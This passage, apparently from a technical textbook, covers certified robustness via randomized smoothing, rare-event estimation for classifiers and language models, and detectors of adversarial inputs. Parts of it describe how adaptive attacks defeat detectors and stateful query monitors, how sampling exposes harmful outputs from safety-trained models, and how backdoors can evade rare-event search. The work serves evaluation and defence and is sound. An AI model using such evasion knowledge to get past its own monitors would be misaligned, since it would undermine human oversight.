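where each value of the noise ε comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Earlier researchers had already proved guarantees for such votes, but their radii were smaller than necessary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest ℓ2 radius that the vote can justify for two classes:

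R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here p is a lower confidence bound on the top class's share of the votes, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. If p is above one half, no change with an ℓ2 norm below R can alter g's answer. With more than two classes, a bound on the runner-up's share can give a slightly larger radius, but most work uses the simpler formula, which is still valid.

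When σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 1.16. With the same σ, R falls to 0.64 when p is 0.9 and to 0.13 when p is 0.6.

To see why the formula holds, suppose someone changes a picture of a cat by a perturbation δ of length t. The noisy copies of the changed picture come from the same cloud of points as before, shifted by t. All the tester knows about f is that it answers "cat" on at least a share p of the original cloud. The worst possible f puts its errors where the shift makes them most common, at the far end of the cloud in the direction of δ. By an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, these errors fill everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ. The boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) from the picture, because a share p of the noise falls short of it. After the shift, the share of "cat" answers is

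Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − t/σ),

which stays above one half as long as t < σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, a change of length 1 could reduce the share from 99% to 63%, but "cat" would still win the vote.

The same formula estimates the distance to an ordinary network's nearest error, assuming its boundary is flat. For the smoothed classifier, it gives a guaranteed minimum distance, because a flat boundary is the worst case. The formula is exact for linear models. In the linear cat-and-dog example, noise with σ = 0.5 leaves 99.7% of the copies classified as "cat", which gives R = 1.35, the true distance to the boundary.

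### Certifying with a finite number of samples

Nobody can compute the exact share of votes for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it in four steps:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent class as a guess.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that class.
3. Calculate a lower bound p on the true share that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above one half, return the class and R. Otherwise abstain.

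The second sample must be new, because a class that won the first vote by luck would have an inflated share of the first sample. If the model classifies 99,100 of the 100,000 new copies as "cat", p is about 0.99.

The number of samples limits the radius even when f assigns all n copies to the same class. In that case, the lower bound on that class's share at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n). The table gives the largest radius this bound allows for σ = 0.5.

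| Unanimous samples | Lower bound p | Largest R |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

Each tenfold increase in samples adds less to the certified radius than the last, so a developer who needs a much larger radius has to raise the noise level, σ. This lowers accuracy because the noise hides more of the image. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers were right on 67% of unaltered images with σ = 0.25, 57% with σ = 0.5 and 44% with σ = 1.

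The 99.9% confidence applies to each image separately. A developer who certifies 50,000 images should allow for up to 50 incorrect radii on average.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

A smoothed classifier works well only if its base classifier works well on noisy images, and ordinary networks do badly on them. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) reports that an ordinary ResNet-50 reached only 4% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. Cohen and colleagues addressed this problem by training the base classifier on noisy images, and reached 49% certified accuracy at the same radius.

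*Denoised Smoothing* avoids retraining the classifier by putting a second network in front of it to remove the noise. The guarantee still holds because the proof treats the two networks together as f. Early denoisers were poor, and the method reached only 33% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model, which learns to remove noise as part of learning to generate images. They matched its noise setting to σ and ran it once per noisy copy. The full step-by-step process takes hundreds of times longer and gave lower accuracy. Without retraining, their method raised certified accuracy at the same radius to 71.1%, 14 points above the previous best.

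*DensePure* (2022) denoises each noisy copy 40 times, using 10 steps each time, and takes a vote among the 40 results before the main vote. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) instead retrains the classifier to cope with the denoiser's mistakes. It searches for noise that makes the denoised inputs hardest to classify, and trains the classifier on those inputs.

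The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet, in percent. For each radius, the second row gives the best result among the methods that Carlini and colleagues compared with their own.

| Method | R = 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| Best before diffusion models | 57.0 | 44.6 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 23.4 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
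| *DensePure* | 77.8 | 67.0 | 54.6 | 42.2 | 25.8 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |

Cohen and colleagues list σ = 0.5 for their result at a radius of 2. This must be a mistake, because 100,000 samples can certify a radius of at most 1.91 at that σ. Later papers give the model's ordinary accuracy as 44%, which matches σ = 1.

The last row comes from only 100 images, so each figure could easily be off by 9 or 10 points, and the row does not establish an improvement on *DensePure*. The comparison with Carlini and colleagues' method is more informative because Hedayatnia and colleagues ran both methods with the same, smaller classifier. Their training beat an ordinary fine-tuned version by 1 to 7 points at the radii in the table.

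*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses σ separately for each image. A small σ gives better accuracy at small radii and a large σ allows larger radii, but the best value differs from image to image. Choosing σ per image would normally break the proof, because an attacker's change to the image could also alter the choice of σ. The method therefore uses a second smoothed model to choose σ and certifies that the choice stays the same within some radius. The final radius is the smaller of this radius and the one certified for the classification. On ImageNet, the paper reports gains over earlier work of 8.6% at a radius of 0.5, 17.1% at 1 and 9.1% at 1.5, with about 60% more computation per answer.

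Newer work also tries to reduce computing time. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) still uses *DensePure* and Carlini and colleagues' method as its leading ImageNet baselines. It reports competitive certified accuracy at 9 to 12 times their speed.

### What a smoothed answer costs

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on a graphics processor to certify one ImageNet image. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for all 50,000 validation images at more than 1,500 processor-hours. *DensePure* needs far more model runs per image. With 10,000 noisy copies of an image, 40 denoised versions of each copy and 10 steps per version, one certificate would take 4 million runs of the diffusion model.

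Predicting a class without certifying a radius takes much less computation. With 100 noisy copies of each image, Cohen and colleagues' classifier took 0.15 seconds per image, but it abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can make the system abstain by pushing the vote close to a tie, without changing the winning class. A product that must always answer therefore gets less protection than its certified radius suggests.

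The proof also covers only the smoothed model g. If a developer certifies g but the product runs the base model f once on each image to save time, the product has no certificate, and an attack on f may succeed well within the radius.

Several methods try to avoid the sampling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) approximates the network as linear around the image, calculates the resulting spread of scores and samples from that spread. This was up to 494 times faster on small devices. The paper offers a theoretical justification, but its confidence bound covers samples from the approximation, not from the network, so a poor approximation could produce a radius that is too large. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote and corrects its predictions using a calibration set. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*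 (2026) proposes substitutes that need less computation and have marginal guarantees, which hold on average over inputs but may fail more often on some kinds of image.

### Weak guarantees for ℓ∞ changes

An ℓ2 radius of R also certifies an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d, because a change's ℓ2 norm is at most √d times its ℓ∞ norm (*Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, 2023).

On small images, an ℓ2 guarantee from smoothing can be enough to cover small ℓ∞ changes. For CIFAR-10, √d is 55.4, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers every ℓ∞ change of up to 2.3/255. Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of test images at that radius with a fine-tuned classifier that was right on 91.2% of unaltered images. The best deterministic result at 2/255 in Kaulen's tests was 66.0%, but that network was right on only 83.5% of unaltered images. At 8/255, however, smoothing would need a radius of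 1.74, and the fine-tuned classifier could be certified on only 35.5% of images at a radius of 1. The deterministic proofs reached 35.5% at the full 8/255.

For ImageNet, √d is 388, so a radius of 3 covers changes of only about 2/255 in every value. RobustBench's usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 would require a radius of 6.1. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, certifying that radius needs a σ of at least 1.6, so the typical noise in each value would exceed the whole range from black to white.

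Other kinds of noise do not solve the problem. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proved that for a wide class of noise distributions, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) showed that any noise that protects every base classifier within a fixed ℓ∞ radius must have variance that grows in proportion to d in 99% of the pixels.

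Two approaches partly address this problem. One is to add more noise to larger pictures. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures can tolerate more noise, since shrinking a picture averages neighbouring pixels and cancels some of the noise. If σ can grow with the picture's width, the ℓ∞ radius at least stops falling as pictures get larger. The other approach is to use more information about the base classifier than how often it predicts the top class under noise. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) describes an existing algorithm that does this, but it is 100 times slower.

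### When a test finds no failures

Smoothing gives the right answer as long as the model classifies a majority of an input's noisy copies correctly. A tester may instead want to know how often the model fails on randomly perturbed inputs, such as photographs with typical sensor noise. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) describes one measure of this, the probability that a perturbation drawn from a stated distribution changes the model's answer.

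Suppose a test finds no failures in n independent samples. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of this is (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for q gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three. With no failures in 3,000 samples, the failure rate is below about 0.1% at 95% confidence. A single failure in 3,000 raises the limit to about 0.16%. It is the same calculation that caps the radius in randomised smoothing, at a different confidence level.

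The rule assumes that the samples are independent and come from the conditions in which the model will run. Three thousand frames from one drive on a sunny day are not independent, and they don't represent winter driving. The rule also fails if the developer changes the model until it passes on a set of samples and then counts those samples as a new test.

As failure rates get lower, confirming them soon takes too many samples. A service that answers a million queries a day at a failure rate of one in a million fails about once a day, and showing that the rate is no higher would take 3 million samples without a failure. For a rate of one in a billion, it would take 3 billion.

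### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting reaches such rates by breaking one rare event into a series of common ones. Webb and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, applied it to image classifiers. It needs a score that shows how close each sample is to a failure, such as the margin of the correct class. If the levels L₁, L₂, … , L_K fall towards zero, then

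P(margin ≤ 0) = P(margin ≤ L₁) × P(margin ≤ L₂, given margin ≤ L₁) × … ,

with L_K = 0. If each factor is one tenth, a rate of one in a billion takes nine stages, since 0.1⁹ = 10⁻⁹.

With 1,000 samples per stage, the method works like this:

1. Draw 1,000 random perturbations of the image and compute the margin for each.
2. Set the next level so that the 100 samples with the smallest margins pass it. Discard the other 900.
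3. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again.
4. Move each copy at random in many small steps, and reject any step that takes it back above the level. The steps must follow a rule that keeps the samples distributed as the original perturbations would be below that level.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the shares that survived.

If every move takes 100 steps, the nine stages need about 800,000 runs of the model. In the ideal case, where the samples at each stage are independent, the estimate would typically be within about 30% of the true rate. Ordinary sampling would need about 12 billion runs for the same precision.

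The estimate can be badly wrong if samples with better scores are not closer to the failures. In a model with a backdoor, for example, samples with a smaller margin may be no closer to the trigger, so the search moves towards other errors or stalls. The first few stages may also leave no surviving samples near a narrow region of failures, and later stages cannot recover it. If each move has too few steps, the copies stay almost identical, and 1,000 samples may contain little more information than 100. Running the method several times from new samples can reveal some of these problems, but if every run misses the same region, the results will agree and still be too low. Cohen and colleagues decided against the method for their certificates because it seemed to lack a formal guarantee at a stated confidence.

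### Rare outputs of language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a simple version of this problem for language models. A model reads random text from a given source, such as English prose or computer code, and always outputs its most likely next token. The task is to estimate how often that output is one particular token when the true rate is too low for ordinary sampling to measure. Wu and Hilton used small transformers so that they could find the true rates by brute force and compare the estimates with them.

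Importance sampling and activation extrapolation are two ways to estimate how often a language model produces a rare target token. Importance sampling draws inputs from a different source that makes the token more common, then weights each input to correct for the change. An input that is 1,000 times more common in the new source counts one thousandth as much. Activation extrapolation uses the model's activations, the internal values it computes before choosing a token. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits each activation into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then combines every such part with every remainder. This turns 1,000 inputs into a million combinations, some of which may produce the target even if none of the original inputs did.

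On two of the networks, always guessing the same probability gave average losses of 6.5 and 6.9 (lower is better). QLD reduced these to 3.8 and 4.9, and the better importance-sampling method on each network reduced them to 2.2 and 3.2. But Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to known true rates. A tester with a real model would not have those rates.

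Importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the rarest tokens, so it returns zero and underestimates their probability. QLD assumes that the two parts of an activation are independent, which they usually are not, and it tends to overestimate the probability of rare events.

Parulekar and Liu applied multilevel splitting to the activations. When overestimates and underestimates were weighted about equally, their method did better than QLD on networks with one and four layers and roughly matched it on a two-layer network. When underestimates were weighted much more heavily, QLD could do better because it tended to overestimate. The splitting method samples from a mathematical approximation of the activations, so it may include activations that no real text would produce.

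Chat systems usually choose tokens at random, so the same question can get a harmless answer many times and then a harmful one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around the training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

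Angell and colleagues estimated such rates with fewer samples by altering the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then using importance sampling to correct for the change. Suppose the altered model gives 250 harmful answers in 500 tries, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to write each one. The estimated rate is 250/500 × 1/5,000, or one in 10,000. In their tests, the method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It can underestimate the rate if the altered model rarely produces the kind of harmful answer that the original would give.

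At rates this low, the judge that labels answers as harmful must also be extremely accurate. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to produce at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries, even if the model never gave any. Importance sampling does not remove this error, because it uses the same judge.

### Forecasting from smaller tests

A test may contain 1,000 questions while the deployed system receives millions, so some question in use is likely to have a higher chance of producing a harmful output than any in the test. Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated this risk by extrapolating from the highest elicitation probabilities in the test. A question's elicitation probability is the probability that the model responds to it with a particular harmful output.

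In a simplified example, one test question in 10 has a probability above 10⁻⁶, one in 100 above 10⁻⁵ and one in 1,000 above 10⁻⁴. These points lie on a straight line on a logarithmic plot. Extending the line suggests that one question in 100,000 will have a probability above 10⁻², although no question in the test did.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of harmful outputs concerning 19 substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 questions to predict what share of questions in deployment would have an elicitation probability above a threshold between 0.1 and 0.9, including cases where no test question exceeded the threshold. Their method, which fits only the upper tail of the probabilities, predicted these shares well. Fitting a log-normal distribution did much worse, because moderate underestimates of the highest probabilities led to extreme underestimates of the share above the threshold.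 Forecasts also varied between test sets, and averaging over many sets halved the tail method's error.

Such a forecast assumes that the questions users ask resemble those in the test and that the trend continues beyond the data. A new way of phrasing requests can break both assumptions. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change a question's rate of harmful answers by several orders of magnitude. They could still forecast average and worst-case harm on unseen questions, but they based these forecasts on many questions together.

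### Average rates and attackers who search

In the linear cat-and-dog example, random changes almost never cause an error, but an attacker can find one that does with a single step of calculation.

The same average failure rate can describe very different risks. Suppose a language model gives a harmful answer to one random prompt in a billion. This could mean that every prompt has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a harmful answer, so an attacker gains nothing by searching for a better prompt. It could also mean that one prompt in a billion always produces a harmful answer, so an attacker who finds such a prompt can reuse it and share it.

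Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee against attackers only because the smoothed model's answer is an average over noisy copies of the picture, and a small change to the picture can shift that average only slightly. A low measured failure rate for an ordinary model gives no such guarantee. Measuring the rate does not change how the model answers, so an attacker can still choose the rare inputs on which it fails.

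## Detecting inputs altered by an attacker

An attacker who has found one of a model's rare errors still has to submit the altered input to exploit it. A detector checks inputs as they arrive, so the system can refuse to answer a suspicious one, ask a person or pass it to a slower, safer model. Developers can add a detector without retraining the classifier, so detection looks easier than making the classifier robust.

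### Signals in a single input

Feature squeezing compares the model's answers before and after simplifying the input. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) notes that inputs can vary in far more ways than the task requires, which gives attackers opportunities to alter them. The detector rounds colour values to fewer levels or replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, then runs the model again. Its score is the total difference between the two lists of class probabilities.

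Suppose a model gives a normal photograph 95% for "cat", 4% for "dog" and 1% for "frog" before rounding, and 93%, 5% and 2% after. Its score is 0.04. If an altered photograph gets 10%, 88% and 2% before rounding and 80%, 17% and 3% after, its score is 1.42.

*Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports a detection accuracy of 98.8% on MNIST and 87.5% on CIFAR-10. One likely reason for the difference is that MNIST digits are almost entirely black or white. Rounding a digit's pixels to two levels undoes any change smaller than half the range, but the same rounding would ruin the colour photographs in CIFAR-10. The original feature-squeezing paper claims to detect only attacks that are not designed to evade the detector.

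Other detectors use the network's activations. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's activations are from the average of the nearest class, relative to their normal spread:

M(x) = min_c √((a − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ_c)).

Here a is the list of activations, μ_c is its average for class c, and the matrix Σ describes how much each activation normally varies and how the activations vary together. If two activations vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, and both are 0.5 away from their averages, the distance is √(0.5² + 5²), or about 5.02. Nearly all of this distance comes from the activation with the smaller standard deviation.

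Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how quickly the number of an input's neighbours grows with distance. In an m-dimensional region, doubling the distance multiplies the number of neighbours by 2^m. If 10 training images have activations within some distance of the input's activations, and 40 have activations within twice that distance, the LID is 2. With 320 instead of 40, the LID is 5. Altered inputs should have a higher LID, because an attack tends to push activations off the surfaces where normal ones lie.

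The LID detector learns from examples of attacks, and it may recognise only the kinds of attack it was trained on. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) report in *A Few Large Shifts* that on ImageNet its AUROC against PGD was 0.98 when its training included PGD and 0.53, little better than guessing, when it did not.

Detectors based on reconstruction error need only normal data. Yun and colleagues train small networks to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last layer. The errors are similar across layers for normal images, but an attack often makes the error much larger at one or a few layers. To test the idea behind this, they compared images with altered copies and measured how much the difference grew from one layer to the next. Attacks caused growth beyond the normal range in 87.5% of cases, compared with 3.6% for cropping, flipping and random noise.

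### Tests on batches

A two-sample test compares a batch of recent inputs with a reference set of clean ones. The usual statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = E[κ(x, x′)] + E[κ(y, y′)] − 2E[κ(x, y)],

where x and x′ are clean inputs, y and y′ come from the batch, and κ measures how similar two inputs are. If both sets come from the same source, inputs are as similar between the sets as within them, and the result is zero.

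To set a threshold, the tester mixes the two sets, splits the mixture at random many times and recalculates the statistic for each split. If the tester raises an alarm only when the original statistic exceeds 95% of the recalculated values, the false-positive rate is about 5%. Setting the threshold this way requires no examples of attacks.

An MMD test on activations is weaker with small batches. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that it detected 91% of batches of 100 altered images but only 59% of batches of 20. They replaced MMD with two statistics, one comparing how widely the activations spread and the other how they respond to random noise. At a perturbation size of 4/255, the new test detected nearly every batch of ten altered images. They also report that it withstood an adaptive attack.

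An alarm applies to the whole batch and does not identify the altered images. It also shows only that the batch differs from the reference set, so harmless changes such as fog or a new camera may trigger it. Zhou and colleagues tested batches in which at least 20% of the images were altered. If an attacker alters one input in 10,000, a batch of ten rarely contains more than one altered image, which is 10% of the batch and below the range they tested.

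### Series of similar queries

Attackers without access to a model's weights may send it thousands of slightly different versions of one image, as the HopSkipJump attack does. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed detecting such series of queries. The system stores each user's recent queries and raises an alarm when the average distance between a new query and the most similar stored ones is too small. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) explains that the operator then blocks the account, so the attacker has to open another to continue.

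Honest users also send similar images, such as frames from a fixed camera or several crops of one photograph. A looser similarity threshold catches more attacks but flags more of these users. On a service with 100,000 users a day, wrongly blocking 0.1% of them would affect 100 people a day. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of these detectors.

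A detector that compares each query with earlier ones must also store them. An uncompressed 224 by 224 colour image takes about 150,000 bytes, so a million queries a day would fill 150 gigabytes. Comparing every query with all earlier ones from the same day would take about 500 billion comparisons. *Blacklight* (2020) describes a detector that reduces both storage and computation by keeping only a compact fingerprint of each query. At 1,000 bytes per fingerprint, for example, a day's queries would fit in one gigabyte. The paper reports that the detector often caught an attack after a handful of queries, when the attack needed several thousand to succeed.

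*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) re-tested four of these detectors, including Blacklight and the 2019 proposal, and found all four highly vulnerable to adaptive attacks. Several modified versions did little better. These detectors also do not protect against an attacker who has the model's weights or a good substitute model, because that attacker may need to send only one query.

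### Ten detectors re-tested

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) re-tested ten detectors from seven papers. In every case, an attacker who knew the detector could defeat it. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

Six of the ten also did much worse than expected against a strong attack that ignored the detector. One had caught 99% of simple attacks, but against the stronger attack it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of normal images. Another worked on MNIST only because the border pixels of its digits are nearly always black and attacks tended to lighten them. That difference did not separate altered images from normal ones on CIFAR-10. An MMD test failed on CIFAR-10 even with 10,000 images.

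The most effective detector ran the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and flagged inputs for which the network's answers varied. On CIFAR-10, attackers needed changes about five times as large to get past it, but people still could not see the changes.

A detector is itself a model, and its decision boundary is the set of inputs where its score equals the threshold. Adding a detector to a ten-class classifier in effect gives it an eleventh answer, "altered". The detector removes only the errors it flags, so the nearest remaining error is at least as far away as before, but it may be hardly any farther. For one detector that Carlini and Wagner tested, the average distance rose only from 0.169 to 0.227. They concluded that no known property separates altered images from normal ones.

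### Turning a detector into a classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proved that good detection would imply good classification. Suppose a classifier and detector together are robust at distance ε around a clean image x, meaning that they classify x correctly without raising an alarm, and at every other point within ε of x they either give the right class or raise an alarm. Someone could then build a classifier that needs no alarm and is right everywhere within ε/2 of x.

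Given an input z, the new classifier searches every point within ε/2 of z until it finds one that the detector accepts, and returns the class of that point. If z is an altered copy of x and lies within ε/2 of it, the search cannot come up empty, because x itself is in range. It may find a different point p, but

‖p − x‖ ≤ ‖p − z‖ + ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

The detector would have flagged p if its class were wrong, so the class is right.

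Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender sends each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one, by choosing the nearer codeword.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be used to build a detector that flags any input within ε/2 of a point the classifier puts in a different class. If an attacker moves x by up to ε and changes its class, the point halfway between x and the altered input still gets the right class, so the detector flags the altered input.

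Nobody could run this search in practice. For a budget of 8/255, it would cover about 10^2,931 versions of a 32 by 32 colour image. Its use is as a check on published claims. Tramèr converts a detector's results into a robust accuracy of at least

1 − (false-positive rate + share of attacks missed + error rate on clean images),

and compares this with the best known classifier at half the budget. One CIFAR-10 detector had a false-positive rate of 20%, missed 19% of attacks with an ℓ2 norm of up to 4, and used a classifier with a 5% error rate. This implies a robust accuracy of at least 56% at a distance of 2, where the best classifier reached 10%.

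The published paper covers 14 detectors, and 12 of them imply a robust accuracy higher than the best known at the time. An earlier version covered 13, and the same was true of 11. The table shows the results for feature squeezing, LID, the Mahalanobis distance and two detectors from 2019, one by Miller and colleagues and one by Roth and colleagues.

| Detector | Test | Budget ε | Implied robust accuracy at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 |
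|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST | 4.2 (ℓ2) | 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 (ℓ∞) | 81% | 59% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.9 (ℓ2) | 75% | 30% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (ℓ∞) | 66% | 79% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0 (ℓ2) | 67% | 54% |

Either the developers of these 12 detectors had unknowingly made a breakthrough in robust classification, or their tests were too weak. Tramèr thinks weak tests are more likely, because most of the developers had not tried adaptive attacks. A detector can pass the check and still not work, because a false claim about its performance can be modest enough to pass.

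### What computing time leaves open

Tramèr's proof does not rule out a fast, robust detector, because the classifier it implies is too slow to use. The check assumes that unlimited computing time would not make robust classification much easier. Tramèr calls this an open question but cites evidence supporting the assumption. In one artificial task, more robustness requires more data regardless of computing power. Adversarial training can also reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, so a lack of computing power does not seem to limit its robust accuracy on new images.

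Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) prove in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* that, for a classification task learnable with limited computation, at least one of two things exists at any sufficiently large computing budget S. One is an attack of about size S that fools every defender much smaller than √S, using inputs that don't stand out from normal ones. The other is a defence of about size S against every attacker much smaller than √S. If S is 10^12 operations, √S is only a million, so this defence might protect only against attackers with far less computing power.

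Researchers have constructed a task with many valid answers in which extra computation after the input arrives gives protection that no fixed model can match. The task is artificial and relies on cryptographic assumptions, but it shows that spending more time on each query can improve protection.

The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, as norms do. Patches are usually measured by the number of neighbouring pixels they cover, and this measure does not obey the inequality.

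### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose a service receives a million inputs and an attacker has altered one in 10,000. A detector that catches 95% of altered inputs at a 1% false-positive rate gives these results:

| | Inputs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Altered | 100 | 95 |
| Normal | 999,900 | 9,999 |

There are about 105 false alarms for each true one, so fewer than 1% of alarms point to an attack. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 while the catch rate stayed at 95%. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would take about 32,000 normal inputs with no false alarms, more than three times the size of the CIFAR-10 test set.

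Many published tests use equal numbers of clean and altered images, as *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) does. This hides how many of a detector's alarms would be false if altered inputs were rare. If a detector catches 95% of altered images and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones, 98% of its alarms in such a test are true. If one input in 10,000 were altered, only 0.5% of its alarms would be true.

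Attacks are more common in some products, such as malware filters. If one input in 100 were altered, the detector in the table would raise about one false alarm for each true one. The effort needed to handle each alarm also matters. Sending 1% of inputs to a slower model may add little computation, but having people examine 10,000 images takes a lot of staff time.

### Judging a detector

Someone who needs to decide whether a detector is worth using can proceed as follows.

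1. Choose a false-positive rate from the expected number of inputs and the cost of an alarm. Set the threshold on clean data that played no part in building the detector. Yun and colleagues sort n clean scores and use the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the chosen rate. With 999 scores and a rate of 1%, this is the 990th smallest. A rate of 0.01% needs at least 9,999 scores.
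2. Measure the false-positive rate again on new normal data, including data from other cameras and conditions. When the data changed substantially, Yun and colleagues' detector flagged too many normal images until they reset its threshold.
3. Report the share of attacks caught at that rate. Carlini and Wagner recommend giving at least the share caught at a 1% false-positive rate, and testing on more than MNIST.
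4. Include strong attacks that the detector's developers did not use to build it, in more than one norm.
5. Run an adaptive attack on the classifier and detector together.
6. Apply Tramèr's check, and compare the whole system with a robust classifier that has no detector.
7. Repeat the tests whenever the classifier changes. A detector that uses a network's activations depends on that network, as *GraphRectify* (2026) points out.

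### Results from 2025 and 2026

The performance of Yun and colleagues' detector depended heavily on whether the attack was adaptive. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.9999 against AutoAttack and 0.96 against Square Attack. But when an adaptive PGD attack targeted the classifier and detector together at 8/255, with a false-positive rate of 5%, only 21% to 23% of the images that the classifier had got right were safe. Raising the false-positive rate to 25% increased that share to only 44% to 54%.

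With an adversarially trained classifier, 93% were safe at the 5% rate. If that classifier were right on 90% of clean images, Tramèr's formula would imply a robust accuracy of at least 79% at 4/255, equal to the best in his comparison. This is possible but a strong claim for a network with fewer than 2 million parameters, and Yun and colleagues call for stronger attacks.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, attacked each of five detectors directly. Their own detector is a second classifier, called a verifier, which they train on adversarial examples made against both networks. It flags an input when it gives a low probability to the class the original classifier chose. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

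| Score | AUROC | Attacks caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 0.79 | 38.8% |
| Highest class probability | 0.03 | 0.5% |
| Energy, calculated from all the logits | 0.02 | 0.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance, simplified | 0.01 | 0.0% |
| Logistic model of activations | 0.03 | 0.0% |

An AUROC near zero means the detector rated the altered images as more normal than real ones. The verifier did much better, but at a 1% false-positive rate it caught only 21.5% of attacks. If one input in 10,000 were altered, it would raise about 460 false alarms for each attack it caught. It caught similar shares under two ℓ∞ attacks that Vashagh and Razavi-Far had not used in training, but only 1.4% under an ℓ2 attack.

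Nearly all of the verifier's advantage came from adversarial training. Without it, the AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.01 in one comparison. Adversarial training also reduced accuracy on clean images, as it usually does. The verifier was right on 85.7% of them, compared with about 93% for the original classifier.

The classifier and verifier together have a robust accuracy of about 27% by Tramèr's formula, under the attacks tried and with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The leading adversarially trained model on RobustBench, a much larger network, reaches 75.3% at the same limit without a detector.

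## Detecting unusual inputs and small defects

Most unusual inputs reach a model by accident. An animal classifier may receive a photograph of a car, or a camera on a production line may record a crack with an unfamiliar shape. Detectors of adversarial examples fail mainly because attackers adjust inputs to evade them, but nobody has adjusted these inputs. They are difficult to detect because developers usually have plenty of normal data but few or no abnormal examples, and the next abnormal input may look nothing like the earlier ones.

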